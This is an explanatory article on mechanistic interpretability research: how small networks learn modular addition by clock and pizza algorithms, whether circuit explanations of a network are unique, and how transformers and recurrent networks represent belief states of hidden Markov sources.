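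Step 2 of the clock multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer's attention mechanism can do this, but its other layers are less suited to multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, therefore fixed the attention so that it gave every position equal weight whatever the input, and trained the network with n = 59. It still learned to add perfectly and still placed the numbers on circles, but its scores did not fit the clock formula. They fitted another algorithm:

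1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Take the point halfway between them, which is
   cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the angle of that point, which gives
   |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).
4. Give each candidate c the score
   |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c),
   and add up the scores from all the circles.

The halfway point between two numbers on the circle lies inside it, like a topping on a pizza. If two pairs have the same sum, their halfway points lie on the same line through the centre. On a clock face, the point between 1 and 2 is at 45°, and the point between 7 and 8 is at 225°, on the other side of the centre. Doubling either angle gives 90°, the position of 3, the correct answer to both sums.

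A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs by using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than about 0.17. Absolute values are easy for these networks to compute because each unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|.

The pizza formula has one factor that the clock formula lacks, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a clock face with k = 1, the right answer gets these scores:

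| Sum | Steps apart | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 6 + 9 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 + 10 = 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the inputs are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre of the circle. The halfway points of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are also at the centre, although these sums have different answers. All twelve candidates score zero, so the scores don't identify the correct answer.

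A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that some can handle pairs of inputs that others can't. With n = 12, even this fails for 1 + 7, because every odd frequency puts 1 and 7 opposite each other and every even frequency puts the candidates 8 and 2 at the same point. With an odd n such as 59, no two numbers are ever exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by deleting circles from the trained networks. With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for inputs at certain distances from each other. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles got every sum right.

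As a second remedy, the pizza networks paired each main circle with another of twice the frequency, on which numbers that were opposite on the main circle coincide. This adds a term −cos(w(a−b)) · cos w(a+b−c) to the score. If that term has half the weight of the main one, the factor in front of cos w(a+b−c) stays between 0.5 and 0.75, where before it ranged from 0 to 1. The right answer to 1 + 7 then gets 0.5. Zhong and colleagues thought that these extra circles mattered little by the end of training, since the network got 99.7% of sums right without them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, give the extra circles a larger role, using them to explain why the scores of supposed pizza networks often look more like the clock's.

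### What decides between them

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with fixed, equal attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention used the clock algorithm and those with mostly fixed attention used the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards more learned attention, probably because the ordinary layers were more capable.

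"The Clock and the Pizza: Two Stories in Mechanistic Explanation of Neural Networks" sorts the networks with two measures. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same distance between a and b, divided by the spread over all pairs. It is low when distance largely determines the score, as in a pizza network. The typical pizza network scored 0.17 and the typical clock network 0.85. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It was 99% for the pizza network, which averages the two embeddings, and 33% for the clock network.

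Some networks fell in between, apparently because they used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. One network can therefore run two algorithms at once, which is different from a single circuit having more than one valid explanation. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that added perfectly had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out their algorithms.

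Distance irrelevance uses only the network's output scores. A clock and a pizza compute the same function if the output is just the chosen answer, but slightly different functions if it is the whole list of scores. An experimenter who has the scores can therefore tell them apart without looking inside the networks.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so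 on. Only 10 is on both lists. The remainders always identify exactly one number below n when the divisors have no common factor and multiply to n, as 7 and 13 multiply to 91.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A neuron can pick out cosets exactly if its frequency shares a factor with n. If n is 66 and the frequency is 11, the neuron's wave repeats every six numbers, so it responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6.

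If n is 67, which is prime, moving six numbers along no longer quite completes a cycle of the frequency-11 wave. The neuron therefore responds nearly equally to 0, 6, 12 and 18, but its response fades further along. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Their abstract algorithm is to choose a few frequencies, use neurons at each frequency to detect which approximate cosets contain a + b, and pick the number that best fits the detected cosets. Networks may detect the cosets in different ways, including those used by the clock and pizza algorithms.

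They also derived how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosine scores. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough when n = 59, six when n is 1,000, and twelve when n is a million. The number grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, written O(log n).

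McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers and multilayer perceptrons (plain networks without attention) with one to four layers. As predicted, the number of frequencies the networks learned grew roughly as the logarithm of n. Almost every neuron in the first layer was close to the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b. Replacing neurons with such formulas did not reduce accuracy over a wide range of training settings, although later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. With n = 66, the networks more often learned frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if they were using something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

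Perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, because they learn about n/2 frequencies, which is nearly all there are. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### Discs, tori and circles

Much of the same team then questioned whether trained networks use the clock at all. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped together all first-layer neurons with the same frequency and studied the shape that their activations trace out over all pairs of inputs. Before the cut-off at zero, each neuron computes roughly

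cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ fix where its two waves peak. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the activations of the whole group depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle. These sums fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the two phases are independent, the group keeps the points separate, and the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The strict clock would give a circle at this stage, and neither case allows that.

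Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of four kinds. Networks with fixed attention, networks with learned attention and perceptrons that add the two embeddings mostly produced discs. Perceptrons that receive the embeddings side by side produced tori. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published had a disc in its first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the strict clock "does not occur naturally in practice", and that all these networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle through different intermediate shapes.

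Their evidence for the disc is good, but saying that the two kinds of transformer use "the same algorithm" is a little too strong. Their measurements of gradient symmetricity show a large average difference between networks with learned attention and those with fixed attention, though the two groups overlap. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also contain a component that depends directly on a + b, as the clock would predict.

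None of this explains why so many networks use circles, which are not the best way to keep 97 possible answers apart. A theory called neural collapse predicts that a classifier will spread its classes out as far as possible, like the corners of a triangle or a tetrahedron, which for 97 classes takes 96 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares the two arrangements. In a typical case, the circle's average prediction penalty is higher by about 0.24, and this gap stays bounded however many classes there are. But training usually also includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. By the paper's measure of this second penalty, the circle scores 13.9 and the spread-out arrangement 96.5. The circle therefore has the lower total penalty once the strength of weight decay exceeds 0.24/82.6, or about 0.003.

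This is the kind of "why" explanation Marr wanted, because it derives the circle from the cyclic structure of the task. It also depends on training, since with weak enough weight decay the same task would favour the other arrangement. The calculation compares only two arrangements and assumes a single circle, whereas most trained networks use several.

### The same steps in different neurons

The implementation can change while the algorithm stays the same. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained perceptrons on addition modulo 31. With an ordinary training method, the computation was concentrated in about 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons, judging by the strength of their outgoing weights. When they changed the method so that every neuron received a training signal of the same size, the computation spread over about 254.

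Networks trained from scratch in this way were about two percentage points less accurate, so they did not compute quite the same function. Applying the method to an already trained network gave a cleaner comparison, because the computation spread out just as widely while accuracy on unseen sums stayed at 99.7%.

Sager and colleagues checked whether all their networks used the same algorithm. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, which rules out the pizza algorithm. But their networks receive the two inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found tori in networks with that design. A torus also gives scores that hardly depend on distance, so the check doesn't establish that the networks use the strict clock.

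The difference in implementation had practical effects that can't be predicted from the function or the algorithm. The spread-out networks were more robust when the experimenters deleted neurons at random. The concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused.

### Is an abstract algorithm only the function restated?

Two of these transformers, one with learned attention and one with fixed attention, both get all 3,481 sums right. In 2023 they counted as using different algorithms, and by the end of 2025 as using the same one. Part of the change was a factual correction, since the supposed clock network turned out to have a disc in its first layer. The rest was a change in the level of description, because McCracken and colleagues treated the differences Zhong and colleagues had measured as details of how a network carries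 out a shared algorithm.

An obvious objection is that any two networks that compute the same function can be said to share an algorithm if it is described vaguely enough, and the vaguest description is "it adds modulo n". In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues come close to inviting this objection by calling their algorithm a computational-level solution in Marr's sense.

A description of an algorithm adds information beyond the function if some system could compute the function without fitting the description. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem meets this condition. A lookup table with 3,481 entries adds perfectly without any frequencies or cosets, and so does a pocket calculator that adds a and b and then subtracts n if the result is too large. A restatement of the function would fit every network that adds correctly, but the single-layer perceptrons that learn n/2 frequencies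 add correctly and still break the logarithmic rule.

The map from torus to circle is less informative. It consists of the two trigonometric identities in step 2 of the clock algorithm, which add numbers on a circle. Any network that starts with circular embeddings and ends with the right answer on a circle computes this map somehow. The informative part of the claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues is that the shapes in between are discs and tori, since they could have found other shapes.

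Multiplication gives another reason to separate algorithms from functions. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, a messier method than the clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from analysing these networks as if they were adding. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3 and looking up 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers relabelled each number by its exponent, only a few frequencies remained, which showed that the network was adding on a circle. Addition and multiplication are different functions, so an algorithm they share can't be a restatement of either. This argument depends on the relabelling being simple and chosen for a reason, because with enough freedom to relabel,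 almost any two networks could be made to match.

The objection also applies to parts of a network. In step 3 of the pizza algorithm, a layer doubles an angle, which Zhong and colleagues verified by trying every input. Yip and colleagues point out that this description only restates the layer's function. By their standard, a better explanation should let someone check the layer's behaviour without running through all the inputs.

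They found an explanation that meets it. Each neuron has a phase φ on the input side and almost exactly 2φ on the output side, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The layer's sum over neurons therefore approximates an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos w(a+b−c),

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, much as in a school introduction to calculus. From the gaps between the phases, Yip and colleagues could calculate a limit on the layer's error without testing every sum. They found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

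How abstract an algorithm should be depends on what someone wants to predict. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts how many frequencies a network will need if n is ten times larger, whether or not the network has attention. The pizza formula predicts that a network left with only one of its circles will get sums wrong when their inputs are nearly opposite each other on that circle, which the approximate theorem doesn't predict.

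## Whether the circuit explanation of a single network is unique

The clock and the pizza were first proposed as explanations of different networks. A single network can also have rival explanations that pass every test but describe different steps or assign the steps to different parts. If this is common, two researchers analysing the same network may reach different circuit-level answers.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of a network's behaviour. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria.

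### Two routes to an explanation

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and a place in the network for each of its steps. Researchers can start with either.

If they start with the place, they look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its units. They judge the circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's:

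circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same output) / (inputs tested).

If they start with the algorithm, they write down a candidate and search the network for activations that match its intermediate values. As with a probe, a match doesn't show that the network uses the value. They therefore test for causal alignment, meaning that the algorithm and the network respond in the same way when someone changes a value:

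1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that supposedly represent some variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs agree.

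XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes P, "at least one input is 1", and Q, "the inputs are not both 1", and outputs 1 if P and Q are both true. With the base (0, 0), P is false and Q is true. With the source (1, 1), P is true. Replacing the base's value of P with the source's makes P and Q both true, so the algorithm outputs 1, although it outputs 0 for each of these inputs on its own. If a neuron represents P, the network should also output 1 when that neuron's value is copied from the source to the base. Any of the four possible inputs can be the base or the source, so a complete test of P covers 16 pairs.

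### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits had zero error. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by choosing a cut-off above which its activation counts as "true". They found about 536 valid readings per circuit on average, or some 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

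When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm-first route. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

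These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list the results for another XOR network in detail, and one of its first-layer neurons can be read as two different gates. With a cut-off at −0.003, the neuron is false only when both inputs are 1. With a cut-off at 0.321, it is true only when both inputs are 0. Its activation therefore has three levels and falls as more inputs are 1. If we describe the neuron as counting the inputs that are 1, we don't need to choose between the two gates.

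The algorithms that passed in that network are also similar to each other. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect placements, and all four compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combine the answers. They differ in whether they use a statement or its negation and whether they use one of the answers twice. The ambiguity about location is more serious, since either of two neurons could represent "at least one input is 1".

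### Several circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that differs from the first. Many use the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that do this task when all connections (edges) outside the circuit are set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name higher every time. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either circuit. The researchers also found a circuit of just three edges, and could still find other good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

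A circuit that can do a task by itself may not be doing it in the intact model. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit, the remaining model chose the right name 46% of the time, no better than chance, although it still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges. The two circuits are therefore not simply independent copies that can take over from each other.

The number of alternative circuits may depend on how strongly the model prefers its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with an intermediate step, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, France in this example. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28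 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preference after seeing some of the results, so the pattern still needs to be tested on new cases.

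### Different circuits, same computation?

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether differences between circuits reflect differences in how a model computes. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sequences of unrelated words that ended by repeating an earlier stretch. The models then had to predict the word that had followed that stretch the first time. Some sequences used rare words and others common ones, a difference that shouldn't matter for copying. A program called ACDC found the circuits by removing, one at a time, edges whose removal barely changed the output.

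Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits. Repeated searches with words of similar frequency produced circuits that differed from each other nearly as much as circuits for rare words differed from those for common words. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands.

The differences had little effect on performance. Edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five kinds of input were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between rare-word and common-word sequences, and in these four models the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of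 the time. The figure was 47% in the smallest model, which often failed at the copying task even without swaps. The swap results are weaker evidence than they seem because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the answer is largely determined, and moving a finished answer would change the output whatever steps had produced it.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these networks, deleting attention heads or ordinary layers confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

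The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about whether two competent analysts would file the same account. Mahale analysed GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, including the method for scoring edges, the way of switching off the rest of the model and the measure of success. Fixed code turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how widely the computation is spread.

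Only 7,561 combinations yielded a circuit that met its own threshold. Among these, 73.2% of pairs led to different statements, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour depended on a widely spread circuit in the early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%). Requiring the same measure of success throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale removed circuit size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still differed on which layers mattered most. The corresponding figure for random circuits was 38.2%, so the real ones contained some information about location, but not much.

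### Where the two studies conflict

Makou and colleagues regard structurally different circuits as interchangeable. Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits are not, because they are correct on different examples.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a sequence | Indirect object |
| What varied | Mainly how common the words were | The settings of the analysis |
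| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's own, except in the smallest model | From 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78% to 93%, except in the smallest model | 60% |

Mahale's main evidence is that the circuits had a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what unrelated mistakes would give.

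This disagreement is weaker evidence against a unique explanation than it seems, because many of the circuits hardly did the task. A third of them had only ten edges, and circuits of that size chose the right name about half the time, no better than guessing. Random guesses also have a kappa of about zero, so a kappa that low between such circuits doesn't show that the same skill has two explanations. Makou and colleagues had already found that a scoring method from the family Mahale used recovered only 2% to 15% of accuracy in most of their models at the circuit sizes that worked for ACDC. But useless circuits can't explain all of the disagreement. Among Mahale's circuits of 1,000 and 2,000 edges, which should work better, more than half of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

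The agreement that Makou and colleagues report is also about what we would expect from circuits whose mistakes are unrelated. If two such circuits are each right with probability p, they will agree on p² + (1 − p)² of examples. Average circuit accuracy in the four larger Pythia models ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, which gives an expected agreement of 79% to 92%. The measured agreement was 78% to 93%. The circuits are about equally good at copying, but these figures don't establish that they compute the same function, which would require them to make the same mistakes.

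The studies also measured different things. Mahale's statements give locations but no steps, so two analysts could disagree about the layers and still describe the same algorithm. Mahale did not try circuits on new kinds of input or swap activations between them, and tested only one model on one task, though a replication on a Pythia model is planned. Makou and colleagues repeated their main analysis on subject–verb agreement with similar results, but they studied one family of models and varied the analysis much less widely.

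Some differences between circuits probably reflect different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed only the frequency of the words, whereas *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits from different variants of a task and finds that they can perform poorly on each other's examples. The model may handle the variants differently, in which case each circuit could be accurate for its own variant.

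Whether the explanation is unique also depends on the size of the parts that make up the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, vary little across examples of a task but also vary little between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change from one example to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the procedure used to find it as well as on the network, and notes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty.

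### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation need only predict a network's behavior and let people change it. Physicists can describe the same motion with forces or with energies, and they don't worry about which description is the real one because both give the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable, as long as researchers say what the explanation is for.

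The position works only if the tests are demanding enough. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held for new questions. The claim that these neurons store the answer passes this test but fails a second one. Replacing their activations with those from a question about a different capital changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same whatever the question. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model needed and gave no sign of representing the capital.

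Researchers could also tighten the criteria for accepting an explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one, and a single extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. They think a more promising criterion is that an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it omits.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

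*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) avoids choosing between explanations by counting two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, XOR formulas that differ only in negated labels are equivalent.

They estimate whether two networks share an algorithm with a score called congruity:

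1. Make two variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. The variants should still use the original algorithm.
2. Check whether the first network's two variants resemble each other at least as closely as one of them resembles a variant of the second network. Resemblance here means how well a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same for the second network.
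4. Repeat for n rounds, and let s be the number of times that a network's own variant was the closer one.

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If a network's own variant is closer in all 200, the networks are easy to tell apart and congruity is 0. If it is closer in 100 of them, as expected by chance, congruity is 1. A weakness of the formula is that it also gives 1 if the first network's own variant is always closer and the second network's never is, even though the two networks then differ systematically.

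Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on a task with known algorithms. The network has to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. For lists of three, the answer is yes for 3, 1, 2 and no for 1, 2, 2. They wrote six algorithms, four of which begin by sorting the list. One of these four then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two algorithms look for duplicates, for instance by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count appears twice.

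They turned each algorithm into 100 transformers of different shapes and sizes, all at least 96% accurate. Transformers with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting group and the other two algorithms. Congruity therefore separated networks that do the same task by different methods and reflected how closely the methods were related.

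For pretrained models, Sun and Toneva used the indirect-object task, for which earlier research had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes share one circuit and Pythia models share another. They made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside the known circuit, then compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

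This result agrees with the earlier research, but it is a weaker test than the calibration. Models in the same family share training text and a tokenizer, so their activations could be similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Comparing two models from one family that solve the task differently would be a better test. The result also depends on which changes the researcher treats as harmless, because that choice determines how detailed the comparison is. A high score doesn't show what the shared algorithm is, though it could save work if someone has already explained the smaller of the two models.

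### What non-uniqueness means for durability

Repeated searches of the same network can find circuits with different edges. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three of Makou and colleagues' searches on words of similar frequency. Low overlap between the circuits found in an old network and its replacement is therefore poor evidence that the mechanism has changed. Researchers first need to know how much the circuits vary across repeated analyses of each network.

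A description of a circuit's steps can be more stable than a list of its edges. For example, language models commonly copy sequences in two steps. Some attention heads record which token came before each position, then induction heads use this record to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Makou and colleagues found 85% to 100% of this mechanism in the core that all five kinds of input shared, so two analysts with different lists of edges could both have discovered it.

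A circuit can be real even if it is not the only one that explains the behaviour. When Makou and colleagues deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the others. But finding one circuit doesn't show that the network has no other way of producing the behaviour. An engineer who disables a circuit to remove an ability therefore has to test whether the ability is gone, including on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

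## When the function settles what a network must represent

A network's function does not determine which of its parts compute it, but it can rule out some internal organisations. If two inputs require different outputs, something in the network has to differ between them before the output appears. This requirement is trivial on its own, but it becomes informative when a network has to keep responding as more input arrives, because the network may need to preserve a difference that does not affect its next output but does affect later ones.

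Researchers have used this idea to prove what must be recoverable from networks that predict sequences and from agents that pursue goals.

### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a source of tokens that is always in one of several states, which an observer can't see. At each step it emits a token and then either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each token x has a matrix T_x, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and goes to state j.

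An observer who knows all the matrices still has to work out which state the source is in. The observer's belief state, η (eta), is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η·T_x / (sum of the entries of η·T_x).

The sum in the denominator is also the probability that the observer should have given to x beforehand.

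Suppose a source has two states, A and B. In state A it emits the token a 90% of the time and b 10% of the time, and in state B these probabilities are reversed. After each token it stays in its state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The matrix for a has the rows (0.72, 0.18) and (0.02, 0.08), where 0.72 is 0.9 × 0.8. The matrix for b has the rows (0.08, 0.02) and (0.18, 0.72). An observer who starts with no idea of the state has the belief (0.5, 0.5).

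1. Token a arrives. Multiplying the belief by T_a gives (0.37, 0.13), which adds up to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives the new belief, (0.74, 0.26).
2. Token b arrives. Multiplying by T_b gives (0.106, 0.202), which adds up to 0.308. The new belief is about (0.34, 0.66).

The observer has seen one token of each kind, but the belief favours B because the b is more recent.

### Why good prediction requires the belief state

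The belief state determines the probability of every possible sequence of future tokens. For instance, the probability that the next three tokens are x, y and z is the sum of the entries of η·T_x·T_y·T_z. Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token, so a network trained on next-token prediction might seem to need less information than the belief state contains.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a source that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After 01, the next token must be the random bit. After 10, either the 0 was the random bit and another 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random bit and a 1 comes next. The right prediction in both cases is 50% for each token. But if the next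 token is 0, then 010 must continue with 0, and 100 must continue with 1.

A recurrent network carries only its running summary from one token to the next. If its summary were the same after 01 as after 10, it would still be the same after a further 0, and the network would make the same prediction in both cases when the correct predictions differ. The same argument applies to any source. The probability of a whole future is the product of the next-token probabilities along it, so if two histories give some future different probabilities, the next-token predictions must differ somewhere along that future. A recurrent network that predicts perfectly therefore needs different summaries for any two such histories.

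For transformers the argument is weaker, because a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at every step. It could keep only the tokens and recompute the belief each time. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that a well-trained transformer has the belief state somewhere in its layers at each position. The argument also doesn't settle what form the information takes. They mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of their prediction tasks perfectly, although its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly.

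### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from small hidden Markov models and looked for the beliefs in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer at each position. One source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. Each new token shrinks the triangle of possible beliefs to a smaller region, and the next token shrinks that region again. The beliefs that occur form a fractal, a pattern made of ever smaller distorted copies of itself.

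They recorded the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream for every possible input and used linear regression to map them to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

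Mess3 is a fairly easy test, however, because its three next-token probabilities are enough to calculate the belief. Any network that outputs them correctly must therefore have that information in its last layer. A second source, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, gives better evidence because an observer passes through 36 beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

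For this source, Shai and colleagues could read the beliefs linearly from all the layers combined, but not from the last layer or any other single layer. Distances between the mapped activations followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that weren't necessary for predicting the next token.

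### The same geometry in other architectures

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, repeated the test on transformers and three kinds of recurrent network (LSTMs, GRUs and plain RNNs). All four architectures learned essentially the same arrangement of beliefs for each source, while networks with random weights gave poor fits. For transformers and LSTMs, the angles between pairs of correct beliefs also closely matched the angles between the corresponding activations after the linear mapping, with R² between 0.99 and 1.00.

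Two of their sources have no finite-state hidden Markov model. One of these, the Bloch Walk, has a short description in the mathematics of quantum mechanics, in which a single qubit replaces the hidden states. An observer's knowledge of the source is then a point in a disc. The networks ran on ordinary computers and received ordinary tokens, yet their activations mapped onto this disc. The fit was far better than the fit to beliefs from an approximate model that uses only the last three tokens, for which R² was between 0.42 and 0.56.

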